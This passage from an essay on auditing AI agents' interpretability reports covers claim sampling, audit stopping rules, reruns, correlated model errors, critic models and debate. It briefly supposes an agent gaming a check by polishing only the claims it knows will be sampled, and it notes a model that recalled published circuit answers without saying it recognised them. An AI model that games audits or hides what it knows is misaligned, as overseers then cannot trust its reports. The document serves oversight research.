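Let N be the number of claims, K the number that are false, and n the number the reader draws at random. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are C(N, n) possible samples, and C(N − K, n) of them contain only true claims. The chance of missing every false claim is therefore

C(N − K, n) ÷ C(N, n)

If 12 of 120 claims are false and the reader draws 26 at random, the chance that none of the 26 is false is 108/120 × 107/119 × … × 83/95, or 4.5%. The sample therefore has about a 95% chance of including at least one false claim.

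When the list is very large, removing one claim hardly changes the share that are false. If that share is p, the chance that n randomly drawn claims include no false ones is close to (1 − p)^n. For p = 10% and n = 29, it is 4.7%. A reader who checks 29 randomly drawn claims and finds none false can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of the claims in the list are false, because if 10% or more were false, a sample with no false claims would occur less than 5% of the time.

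The next table assumes 15 minutes per claim and a reader who recognizes every false claim in the sample.

| Claims checked, out of 120 | Expert hours | Chance of finding at least one of 12 false claims | Chance of finding one particular false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.25 | 63% | 7.5% |
| 26 | 6.5 | 95% | 22% |
| 60 | 15 | Over 99.9% | 50% |
| 114 | 28.5 | 100% | 95% |

The first row is close to the 2.3 hours that Bai and colleagues' experts spent on an agent's answer to an open question. Fifteen minutes may be enough to compare a number with its log, but redoing an analysis takes longer. In *Kosmos*, a study of an AI system that analyzes scientific data, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) assume that an expert needs two hours for one analysis. At that rate, 26 claims would take 52 hours.

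### When one false claim is enough

Plain random sampling works badly for mechanism reports because it can easily miss a false key claim, as the last column of the table shows. A key claim is one that would overturn the main conclusion if it were false. If one of a report's 120 claims is a false key claim, a random sample of 26 has only a 22% chance of including it.

Claims also depend on one another. Suppose an agent reports 40 results from ablations that it says removed the repeated-name information, but the ablations used an average over ordinary task sentences, which leaves that information in. All 40 numbers may match the log, but the report misinterprets them because the statement about what was removed is false. The sampling formula still holds, since it only requires a random draw, but it counts that statement as just one of 120 claims.

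A better plan is to check every key claim and sample the rest. If the report has eight key claims, the reader checks those and draws 18 of the other 112, for the same total of 26. The reader is then certain to examine any false key claim. If 12 of the other 112 claims are also false, the reader has an 89% chance of drawing at least one, so the smaller sample lowers the chance of finding one only a little.

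Finding the key claims takes judgement. A reader can start from the conclusion, work back through the "depends on" column, and ask at each step whether the conclusion would still hold if the claim were false. If the reader misses a key claim, it stays among the 112 and has only a 16% chance of being selected.

### Sampling more where errors are common

Stratified sampling divides the list of claims into groups and samples each one separately, so a reader can check more of the claims that are likelier to be wrong. The Kosmos study shows how much error rates can differ between groups. In that study, scientists tested 102 statements from three reports without seeing the system's code or citations.

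| Basis of the statement | Share the scientists supported |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Published literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% |

These percentages are based on 55, 28 and 19 statements. Interpretations therefore made up 19% of the statements but 38% of the failures. The company that built Kosmos ran the study and chose the three reports as representative, so the overall accuracy of 79.4% may not apply to other reports. If circuit reports follow the same pattern, a reader should check a larger share of the claims about what a head does than of the claims about measured scores.

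When a reader checks a larger share of some groups than of others, each checked claim has to count for the number of claims it represents. If a reader checks 10 of 50 interpretations and 10 of 70 measurements, each checked interpretation counts as five claims and each checked measurement as seven. Alfaqeeh and colleagues oversampled numbers that their tool had matched to a source. People found 53 of the 211 genuine claims unsupported. In 47 of those 53 cases (89%), the number existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Weighting to correct for the oversampling lowered that share to 81%.

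Their papers covered fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. No audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to have sampled claims from AI-written reports about circuits. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes a related tool, which uses a language model to check whether a written account of a circuit gives evidence for each item on a checklist. But the tool doesn't sample claims, and the evidence given in an account can be wrong.

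### Lessons from factory inspection

Factories faced a similar problem when they couldn't afford to inspect every part. Dodge and Romig, who worked on inspection for the Bell telephone system, published an economical sampling method in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929). An inspector tests a sample from a batch and accepts the batch if the sample has no more than a set number of defects. Otherwise, the inspector checks every remaining part. Dodge and Romig extended the method in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941).

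The strictest limit doesn't always require the least checking. In one of Dodge and Romig's examples, a buyer wants at most a 10% chance of accepting a batch of 1,000 parts if 3% are defective. Normally, only 0.45% of the factory's parts are defective.

| Defects allowed in the sample | Sample size | Chance that a normal batch fails | Average number of parts inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 28.7% | 340 |
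| 1 | 125 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 2 | 170 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 3 | 210 | 1.6% | 223 |

A sampling plan that allows no defects needs the smallest sample, but it fails so many good batches that inspecting them in full takes more work than the small sample saves. A reader who checks 26 of a report's 120 claims and allows no failures has the same problem. If the only false claim is a harmless miscopied number, the report has a 22% chance of failing, and checking the remaining 94 claims would then take another 23.5 hours.

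Dodge and Romig designed their tables for similar parts made under the same conditions. They also warned that sampling may be unsuitable for characteristics of "vital importance" to how a product works. Both points support checking every key claim and sampling the rest.

### Stopping rules from election audits

A reader who planned for no failures also needs to know what to do after finding one. Stark (2008), in *Conservative statistical post-election audits*, criticized earlier rules for checking election results because they specified how many precincts to recount to find at least one error, but not what to do if an error turned up. Under his alternative, officials keep enlarging the sample until the evidence confirms the winner or they have recounted everything. He also showed that no fixed percentage short of 100% is always enough, because a close election needs more checking.

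These procedures became known as risk-limiting audits. The risk limit is the maximum chance that an audit will stop without a full recount when the announced winner actually lost. Lindeman and Stark (2012) explain a simple version in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*. Suppose the winner's reported share is 60% of the vote. Auditors start a score at 1, draw ballots at random, and multiply the score by 1.18 for each vote for the winner and by 0.82 for each vote for anyone else. They stop when the score passes 9.9 and order a full recount if it falls below 0.011. They need about 120 ballots on average if the reported 60% is accurate, but about 3,860 if the winner's true share is only 52%.

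A similar score works for a long list of claims. The reader starts at 1, multiplies the score by 1.089 for each claim that passes and by 0.2 for each that fails, and accepts the list if the score reaches 20. These multipliers come from comparing a report with 2% false claims to one with 10%. A pass is 0.98/0.90, or about 1.089, times as likely in the better report, and a failure is 0.02/0.10, or 0.2, times as likely. If no claims fail, the reader stops after 36. One failure raises this to 56, which adds five hours at 15 minutes per claim.

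If at least 10% of the claims are false, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. This follows from Ville's inequality, which *Adaptively Weighted Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (2023) uses for the same purpose. The reader can therefore look at the score after every claim without increasing the risk.

Adding unplanned checks after a failure gives a bad report a second chance to pass. A reader who finds one failure in 29 sampled claims might check 17 more, because one failure in 46 is normally enough to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%. If 10% of the report's claims are false, this option raises its overall chance of passing from 4.7% to 7.2%.

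A single false key claim can change a report's conclusion. One miscounted ballot rarely changes the winner of an election, so the closest electoral equivalent is a contest decided by one vote. For audits that compare individual ballots with the machine's record, Lindeman and Stark give a required sample size of 4.8 divided by the margin as a share of ballots cast, assuming a 10% risk limit and no discrepancies. A one-vote margin among 120 ballots would require 576 draws, so counting all 120 is easier.

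Audits of more complicated elections treat the result as a set of assertions that must all be true. The procedure in *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (2021) certifies the result only after every assertion has passed its own test, or after a full count. The same applies to a report's key claims, so if one of eight fails, the seven that pass don't make up for it.

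### When the checker makes mistakes

Dodge and Romig assumed that inspectors never overlook a defect. Readers and language models do. If a checker recognizes a share s of the false claims it examines, the chance of finding none in a very large set becomes

(1 − p × s)^n

Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as their human annotators. The model wrongly accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported claims, so s, the share it caught, was 64%. With that checker, ruling out an error rate of 10% takes 46 draws, compared with 29 for a checker that catches every false claim. In the report with 12 false claims among 120, a sample of 26 has an 84% chance of exposing at least one, down from 95%.

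People make mistakes too. When one of the annotators relabeled 20 claims without seeing the original labels, only 75% of the labels stayed the same. In mechanism reports, Bai and colleagues' experts found 63% of the recorded failures, assuming all of those failures were genuine.

The formula also assumes that misses are independent of each other. A checker who misunderstands ablation may approve every claim based on it. A larger sample won't fix that, but a second checker with different knowledge might.

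False alarms matter as well. Let f be the share of true claims that the checker wrongly rejects. The share it flags, r, is then

r = p × s + (1 − p) × f

which gives an estimate of the real error rate:

p = (r − f) ÷ (s − f)

Claude wrongly rejected about 5% of the supported claims. If it flagged 20 of 120 claims, about 15 of those flags would be correct, and the estimated total of false claims would be about 24. The estimate doesn't identify the roughly nine false claims Claude missed. The error rates also come from tracing numbers to files, and they could be quite different for judging what an attention head does.

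People need to review some of the claims a checker accepts as well as those it rejects. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), human reviewers kept 14 of 20 automated labels. The records weren't a random sample, and the reviewers could consult evidence the software didn't have, so this result doesn't imply an error rate of 30%.

### Fix the report before drawing the sample

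The reader should save a copy of the report and its claim list before choosing which claims to check. An agent that knew in advance which claims would be checked could take care over those and neglect the others, so the sample would no longer represent the report.

If the agent corrects only the sampled claims, the error rate among the rest stays the same. Suppose 12 of 120 claims are false. A sample of 26 contains 2.6 false ones on average, and after the agent corrects those, about 9.4 of the remaining 94 are still false, or 10%. A revised report therefore needs a new sample.

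According to Lindeman and Stark, election officials in Merced County, California, posted a record in 2011 of how software had read each ballot before they drew a random sample to check, so that anyone could verify that the readings didn't change. The four people present then each contributed two digits to the seed for the random selection, so no one person could control it. All 198 ballots they drew, out of 7,120, matched the record. Someone checking an agent's report can take similar precautions by saving the report and then rolling dice to choose the seed.

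### How many prompts for one claim?

Testing a single claim also requires sampling, because a claim about a head covers many more prompts than anyone can run. For example, researchers studying the name task had labeled the retested head, head 2.6 in Pythia-160M, a "previous-token head". In Haklay and colleagues' 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42%.

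If the examples were independent, the 95% margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the true rate for this kind of text is probably between 34% and 50%. That range is low enough to doubt that the head usually attends most to the previous token. With 20 prompts, the number Haklay and colleagues gave their agent for each task, the range would have been about 20% to 64%. Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 385 prompts.

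Testing more prompts can't settle what the label means, because papers measure attention to the previous token differently. Haklay and colleagues counted how often the previous token ranked first. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) measures the average share of attention it receives, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies the label to a head that, on average, gives the previous token most of its attention. Suppose a head gives the previous token 90% of its attention on one text, but on another gives it 30% and a different token 40%. The previous token averages 60% but ranks first only half the time. The 42% figure therefore doesn't rule out the label under every definition. However, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found that a different head in Pythia-160M, head 3.2, has by far the strongest preference for the previous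 token.

The kind of prompt also matters, because head 2.6 could follow the pattern on the name task's sentences and still fail on ordinary text. A reader could draw 100 prompts each from the original templates, prose, computer code and dialogue, and report the four results separately. If the pattern held for 90% of the prose prompts and 10% of the code prompts, an average of 50% would not show that difference.

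The number of prompts also depends on how close a result is to the threshold for success. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested claims that a small set of heads carries the answer to a task. The test patched in the heads' activations from another input and measured how often the model's answer changed to match that input. The number of trials needed grew with the inverse square of the gap between the success rate and the threshold. If the threshold is 90%, a set of heads that succeeds 91% of the time needs roughly 25 times as many trials as one that succeeds 95% of the time.

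The researchers confirmed 220 of 223 claims in models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and 89% took a number of trials within the predicted range. They tested their own claims, not a sample from an agent's report, but a reader could use the same rule to plan compute. The reader could roughly estimate the gap with a short pilot run, then test the claim on fresh prompts.

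## What does an independent rerun add?

A reader who checks a sample of an agent's claims still depends on the agent's own experiments, and replaying its code repeats any mistake in that code. In an independent rerun, a person or another agent investigates the same question without seeing the report's conclusions, and the reader compares the two results. If both show that head 9.9 copies names, the claim becomes more credible, though less so if the two investigations could have made the same mistake.

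### Four kinds of rerun

| Rerun by | What it shares with the original | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| The same model in a fresh session | Training, habits and instructions | Slips and lucky results that vary between runs |
| A different model | Instructions, published research and much of the training text | Mistakes peculiar to one model |
| Any model, using a different method | Instructions, and possibly the model's habits | Results that depend on one kind of experiment |
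| A human team | Instructions and published research | Mistakes that language models have in common |

*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), a test of data analysis by language models, found that results differed between runs of the same model with identical settings. It recommends using models from at least two companies.

Changing the method helps when the original method gives misleading results, as the logit lens did for the layer 31 MLP in Llama-3-8B's addition circuit. A second agent using the logit lens would make the same mistake, even if it ran on another company's model.

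Human teams bring different habits, but they cost far more and may not agree either. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes 73 teams that tested one social-policy hypothesis on the same data and disagreed on whether the effect was positive or negative. Few research groups can afford a study like that, so the paper's own experiment used 150 Claude Code agents, with one stock-market dataset and six hypotheses.

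A rerun by an agent uses about as much compute as the original work because it starts from scratch. The agent that Haklay and colleagues built uses 14.2 tool calls per component, so a circuit of 18 heads takes about 256 calls, and a rerun takes about 256 more. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), which had agents analyze the same data independently, stopped each run after 60 minutes or 250 messages.

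A person only has to write the instructions for the rerun and compare the conclusions. If they differ, someone also has to find out why, which may mean checking both projects in full. Bai and colleagues' experts spent 2.3 hours on an open question, so at that rate two checks would take 4.6 hours.

### An agent against six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues tested how well their agent could reproduce the work of human experts. They gave it the components of six published circuits, but not the roles the experts had assigned to them.

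| Task | Model | Components | Groups with a shared role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Name the recipient | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Complete a later year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Complete an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Give a listed object's color | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Say which object is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

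The agent analyzed every component three times. A second language model, GPT-5, then matched each resulting description to one of the experts' descriptions for that circuit. For comparison, Haklay and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one pass. In this setup, the model couldn't run its own experiments.

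Both versions came fairly close to the experts, though neither matched them consistently. The agent did about as well as the one-shot version, so choosing its own experiments did not consistently bring it closer to the experts. The agent also tested its ideas on new kinds of sentence, such as one about a company and a client instead of two people, but the scoring did not count this.

The matching was also lenient. GPT-5 chose from two to seven published descriptions, so a vague answer could still be matched to the right one. In the year task, one group contains all four MLPs and the other all eight heads, so a judge could match all 12 components correctly from their type alone.

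### Memory and guesswork

An agent may also agree with the experts because their papers were in its training data. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the name circuit from memory, without experiments or web access. The answer printed in their paper lists all 16 heads in five of the six groups, with their roles. It wrongly adds two heads to the group that detects repeated names. GPT-5 also recalled parts of the circuit, so the judge and the agent weren't independent of each other.

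Claude's analysis didn't reveal that it knew the published answers. It never mentioned recognizing the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the original paper's terms. It also made mistakes, so an imperfect match with the published answers doesn't rule out memory.

Two agents can also agree because they guessed the same explanation. Claude repeatedly denied knowing the box circuit, but after seeing one example prompt, it outlined a mechanism broadly like the published one. It said the model links each object to its box, finds the box named in the question and copies the object. If an explanation is that easy to guess, a second agent may propose it whether or not the model works that way.

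Someone who commissions a rerun can make recall harder by renumbering the heads within a layer. This doesn't change the model's behaviour, because the heads in a layer work in parallel and the model adds up their outputs. A remembered "9.9" would then refer to the wrong head. The agent could still remember that such circuits contain name movers. Asking a question nobody has published on would remove that advantage too, but the agent could still guess.

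### Scrambling the evidence

To find out whether the agent used its experimental results at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed in scrambled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

At α = 0 the agent saw the real results, and at α = 1 it saw only scrambled ones. Accuracy on the name circuit hardly changed until α rose above 0.7, then fell substantially for both the agent and the one-shot version. An agent that only recited the paper would have done equally well at every value of α, so memory can't explain the whole performance.

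The lack of change at lower levels of scrambling is harder to interpret. Suppose a head gives "Mary" 80% of its attention, and full scrambling moves that 80% to a random word. At α = 0.7, "Mary" still receives 24% and the random word 56%. The random word changes from prompt to prompt, but the right name always keeps its share, so an agent that compared ten prompts could still find the pattern. The agent could also have supplied the pattern from memory.

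The test doesn't show whether the agent would reject a false published claim, because it treated the published account as correct. Testing this would require a circuit whose published description is known to be wrong, or a model altered so that the published description no longer holds.

### How much an agreeing rerun should change a reader's mind

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true, and a rerun confirms true claims 90% of the time. Let f be the share of false claims that it also confirms. If the rerun agrees, Bayes' rule gives

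probability that the claim is true = (0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × f)

If f is 20%, the probability rises to 91%. If shared memory raises f to 80%, the probability rises only to 72%, so the rerun adds almost no information. The expert hours below are based on an assumed 15 minutes to compare two reports, plus 4.6 hours whenever the reports disagree.

| | Rerun confirms 20% of false claims | Rerun confirms 80% of false claims |
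|---|---|---|
| Belief after agreement | 91% | 72% |
| Belief after disagreement | 23% | 54% |
| How often the reports disagree | 31% | 13% |
| Average expert hours | 1.7 | 0.8 |

The less informative rerun takes half as much of the expert's time, because it leads to fewer disagreements. A team that judged reruns by how smoothly they went would therefore prefer the less informative kind.

Repeating a less independent rerun is a poor substitute for doing a more independent one. It would take 13 agreeing reruns of the 80% kind to provide as much evidence as one of the 20% kind, even if each had a separate chance of catching a false claim. Reruns that share a memory don't have separate chances, so it would take more than 13, and possibly no number would be enough.

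### How often different models make the same mistake

The value of f for interpretability agents is unknown, but researchers have measured shared errors in other tasks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

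The correlation between their errors, ρ, averaged 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For three judges, that gives 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4 independent judges. In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families were worth about 2.2 independent judges on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would have been right about 99.99% of the time. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct and chose to include many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the answers counted as shared errors may be reasonable readings.

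It is unclear how much switching to another company's model helps. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling, found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference, with correlations of 0.40 among three Gemini models and 0.42 between leading models from different companies. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one (which anyone can download) was only 0.07. But the small models were right just 66% of the time, so a weak model can be a poor choice for a rerun even if it is independent.

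*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found across more than 350 models that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Those models are now old, but more recent results suggest the same.

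Programming is closer to what interpretability agents do. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers at two universities separately wrote the same missile-launch program, and their programs often failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 48 programs written by agents running on various models. Out of a million test inputs, 429 made at least two programs fail, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

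Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A person who commissions a rerun can cause the same problem by asking which heads "copy the name". Both agents will then look for copying, and perhaps neither will consider another explanation.

Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement expected if failures were independent, but less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. For code, at least, using a second model is better than running a second session with the same one.

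The most favorable evidence comes from mathematics. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had models from four companies solve problems separately, then used their most common answer to choose among 12 solutions by one model. On 30 competition problems, this selected a correct solution 57% of the time, compared with 37% for a vote among the 12 solutions. The four models never all gave the same wrong answer on those problems, but they did 14% of the time on a broad test with ten answer options per question.

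Liu attributes the difference partly to the format, because wrong answers are more likely to match when there are only ten options. A rerun should therefore ask an open question. Two agents that separately pick head 9.9 from 144 heads provide stronger evidence than two that answer "yes" when asked whether head 9.9 matters, as long as neither remembers the published answer.

### Swapping the heads

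Haklay and colleagues propose a check that doesn't depend on an expert's answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely affect the model. They swapped the weights that determine where each head attends (KQ) and, separately, the weights that determine what it writes (OV). They then measured the change in the model's next-word predictions on 40 prompts:

distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ × (√JSD for the KQ swap + √JSD for the OV swap)

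The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they become more different. If the two square roots are 0.1 and 0.3, the distance between the heads is 0.2.

A silhouette score then shows whether heads are closer to their own group than to others. For each head, let a be its average distance to the rest of its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is

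(b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b)

and runs from −1 to 1. A head with a = 0.20 and b = 0.25 scores 0.2. The table gives the average score for each way of grouping the heads.

| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average (best run) | One-shot, average (best run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
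| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Colors | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

The agent's groups were better than random ones on every task but worse on average than the experts'. Its best run beat the experts on three tasks, and the gap between its average and best runs shows how much the result of a single run depends on luck. On the acronym task, a reader could have received groups scoring 0.30 or groups scoring below zero.

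The swaps need compute but no expert. An 18-head circuit has 153 pairs of heads, so two swaps per pair on 40 prompts take 12,240 runs of the altered model.

The score doesn't depend on how an agent describes its groups, so an agent that grouped the name movers correctly but called them verb detectors would get the same score. Two heads that do almost nothing on the task would also seem interchangeable. Even the experts' groups scored no higher than 0.21, which could mean that the groups are loose or that the test is a rough measure of shared function. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

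### When the two reports disagree

When a rerun disagrees with the original report, one of them may be wrong, as when MechEvalAgent's rerun exposed the acronym correlation based on only 20 examples. But careful analysts can also reach different conclusions from the same data. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes a study by Bertran and colleagues in which AI analysts disagreed about as widely as human teams had in similar exercises. Changing the model or the persona in its instructions shifted the conclusions, even in analyses that an AI reviewer judged sound.

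Sometimes the claim is too vague for either report to be wrong. Head 2.6 in Pythia-160M was one example, and the box circuit contains many more. The experts had labeled 40 of its heads "value fetchers", meaning heads that find the right object and copy it. When Haklay and colleagues tested them on 500 prompts, one head attended most to the right object 90% of the time and another only 2%. 28 of the 40 did so less than half the time. The label may describe what the heads do as a group, but it describes many of them poorly as individuals.

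Two different descriptions of a head can also both be right. Researchers who studied names in GPT-2 small called head 9.9 a name mover, while those who studied acronyms called it a letter mover. Both descriptions fit a head that copies what it attends to. But one of the agent's reports described the head as specialized for human names, which conflicts with its role in the acronym circuit.

A reader can tell these cases apart by comparing what each description predicts on the same new prompts. If the predictions differ, an experiment can show which is wrong. If they match on a wide range of prompts, the descriptions may mean the same thing. If a description is too vague to yield a prediction, its author needs to make it more specific before anyone does another rerun.

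## Can a second language model find the errors?

A critic is a second language model that looks for errors in the original report, whereas an independent rerun produces another report for the reader to compare with it. A critic can save experts time because judging one named flaw is usually quicker than searching a whole report.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One model writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The first model defends the function by tracing through it. The second disputes one step, which calls a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading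 the rest of the code.

### From a weak claim to a test

Suppose a report says that head 9.9 in GPT-2 small is specialized for human names, as one of the agent's reports in Haklay and colleagues' study did. A critic could handle that claim in five steps:

1. Quote the claim and state which conclusions depend on it.
2. Name a rival explanation, such as that the head copies any word it attends to.
3. Design an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results. Here the critic could run the copying test on 500 names and 500 ordinary nouns. A head specialized for names should copy names far more often. A general copier should copy both about equally often.
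4. Write down both predictions, with a threshold, and run the test.
5. Pass the claim, the predictions, the result and the code to a person.

The person has to decide whether the test was fair (the nouns might be rarer words than the names) and whether the result contradicts the report. Both take less thought than coming up with the rival explanation. If the critic stops at step 2, it saves much less time, because it could write "this may not generalize" about almost any claim and the person would have to do the remaining steps.

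HyVE, Khan and colleagues' circuit-explaining agent, already follows part of this procedure. Before each test, it writes down which result would support its hypothesis and which would refute it. But the same model proposes the hypothesis and designs the test, and its plans often left part of the hypothesis untested. A separate critic might notice the gap.

Critics also need to know which flaws are common in the field. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* pairs common pitfalls with tests. If a report shows only favorable examples, the critic can try random ones. If the claim is that a feature represents a concept, the critic can measure how often the feature is inactive when the concept is present. The paper also warns that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigor. It describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about one mechanism. A third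 study later found that both were partly correct but not comparable, because their methods differed. A critic that had to mark each claim true or false could not report such a finding.

### How many flags a person has to read

In a hypothetical report, 10 of 100 claims are false. A critic flags eight of the false claims and 18 of the 90 sound ones. A person who examines the 26 flagged claims and judges each one correctly finds eight errors. The other two false claims are among the 74 that nobody examined.

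Checking the 26 claims the critic flags takes 6.5 hours at 15 minutes each, compared with 25 hours for checking every claim. A random sample of 26 claims would take just as long but contain only 2.6 false ones on average. The critic would miss a particular false claim, such as one that would overturn the conclusion, 20% of the time, compared with 74% for the random sample. This assumes that important errors are no harder for the critic to spot than others.

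The saving shrinks as false alarms increase. In every row below, the critic catches eight of the 10 false claims.

| Sound claims flagged, out of 90 | Claims to examine | Expert hours | Share of flags that are right | Expert time per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 100% | 15 minutes |
| 9 | 17 | 4.25 | 47% | 32 minutes |
| 18 | 26 | 6.5 | 31% | 49 minutes |
| 45 | 53 | 13.25 | 15% | 99 minutes |
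| 72 | 80 | 20 | 10% | 150 minutes |

In the last row, the critic flags 80% of the false claims and 80% of the sound ones, so a person would do equally well by picking 80 claims at random.

False alarms also make up a larger share of the flags when the report contains fewer false claims. If only two of the 100 claims are false and the critic is as accurate as before, it flags about 1.6 false claims and 19.6 sound ones. The person then examines about 13 flags for each error found, which takes about 3.3 hours. As research agents improve, their critics need lower false-alarm rates to remain equally useful.

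When Claude Opus 5.5 traced numbers for Alfaqeeh and colleagues, it caught 64% of false claims and flagged about 5% of sound ones. At those rates, a person would examine about 11 of the 100 claims in under three hours, but 3.6 false claims would remain among the other 89.

However accurate the critic is, someone should also check a sample of the claims it didn't flag. In the original example, checking 18 of the 74 unflagged claims would take another 4.5 hours and have a 43% chance of finding at least one of the two remaining errors. If the reader can identify the key claims, checking those by hand, flagged or not, is a better use of that time.

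These calculations assume that examining a flagged claim takes as long as examining any other. It may take less time if the flag comes with a decisive experiment, and more if the flag is vague, because the reader has to work out what the supposed error is.

### Do people find more errors with help?

In an early study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people listed the flaws in summaries of stories and articles. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to detect. People found that flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they could also see up to eight critiques from a model. The help didn't noticeably increase the share of invalid objections. The writers of those summaries judged 71% of the objections valid when people had seen the model's critiques and 73% when they hadn't.

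People took slightly longer with a critic's help because they wrote down more flaws. Their instructions were to cover every flaw they could, so the experiment shows that a critic can help people find more flaws in about the same time, but not whether they could safely stop earlier.

Saunders and colleagues also compared models' ability to detect a flawed answer with their ability to explain what was wrong. They found no clear sign that the second ability was catching up with the first as models grew. A model may therefore pick up signs that a claim is false without stating an objection. A reader could ask the critic for a list of flaws and a probability that each claim is false, then look closely at any claim given a high probability but no reason.

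OpenAI tested the idea on code two years later in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). It paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, then compared reviews by people and by models. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. Both ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version trained to criticize, caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

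The models also reported far more trivial or nonexistent problems than people did. Reviews that listed more problems were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. People who edited CriticGPT's reviews wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, and included fewer false or trivial problems than CriticGPT did by itself.

McAleese and colleagues then ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated "flawless". Whenever it reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of those cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two rates aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. About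 three-quarters of the reviews prompted by a critique found no serious problem, which is useful to know when deciding how many critiques to read.

The programs were usually short, and the study didn't cover bugs spread across many lines. Errors in mechanism reports are often spread out, as when an agent misdescribes what a whole series of ablations removed.

### One adviser or two opponents

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using hard questions about science-fiction stories (the lead author is not the Khan who led the work on HyVE). The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't and had to choose after three rounds of argument. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half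 the cases.

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% right | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, model judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single adviser. An agent's report is like the single-adviser case, since the agent argues for one answer and nobody replies. If the same pattern holds for claims about circuits, a critic will become more useful as reports become more persuasive.

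Software checked every quotation the debaters used against the story and marked the genuine ones, so neither side could invent evidence unnoticed. A critic of a circuit may lack such a check. The closest equivalent is a logged experiment that the judge can rerun, but the two sides may still disagree about what its result means.

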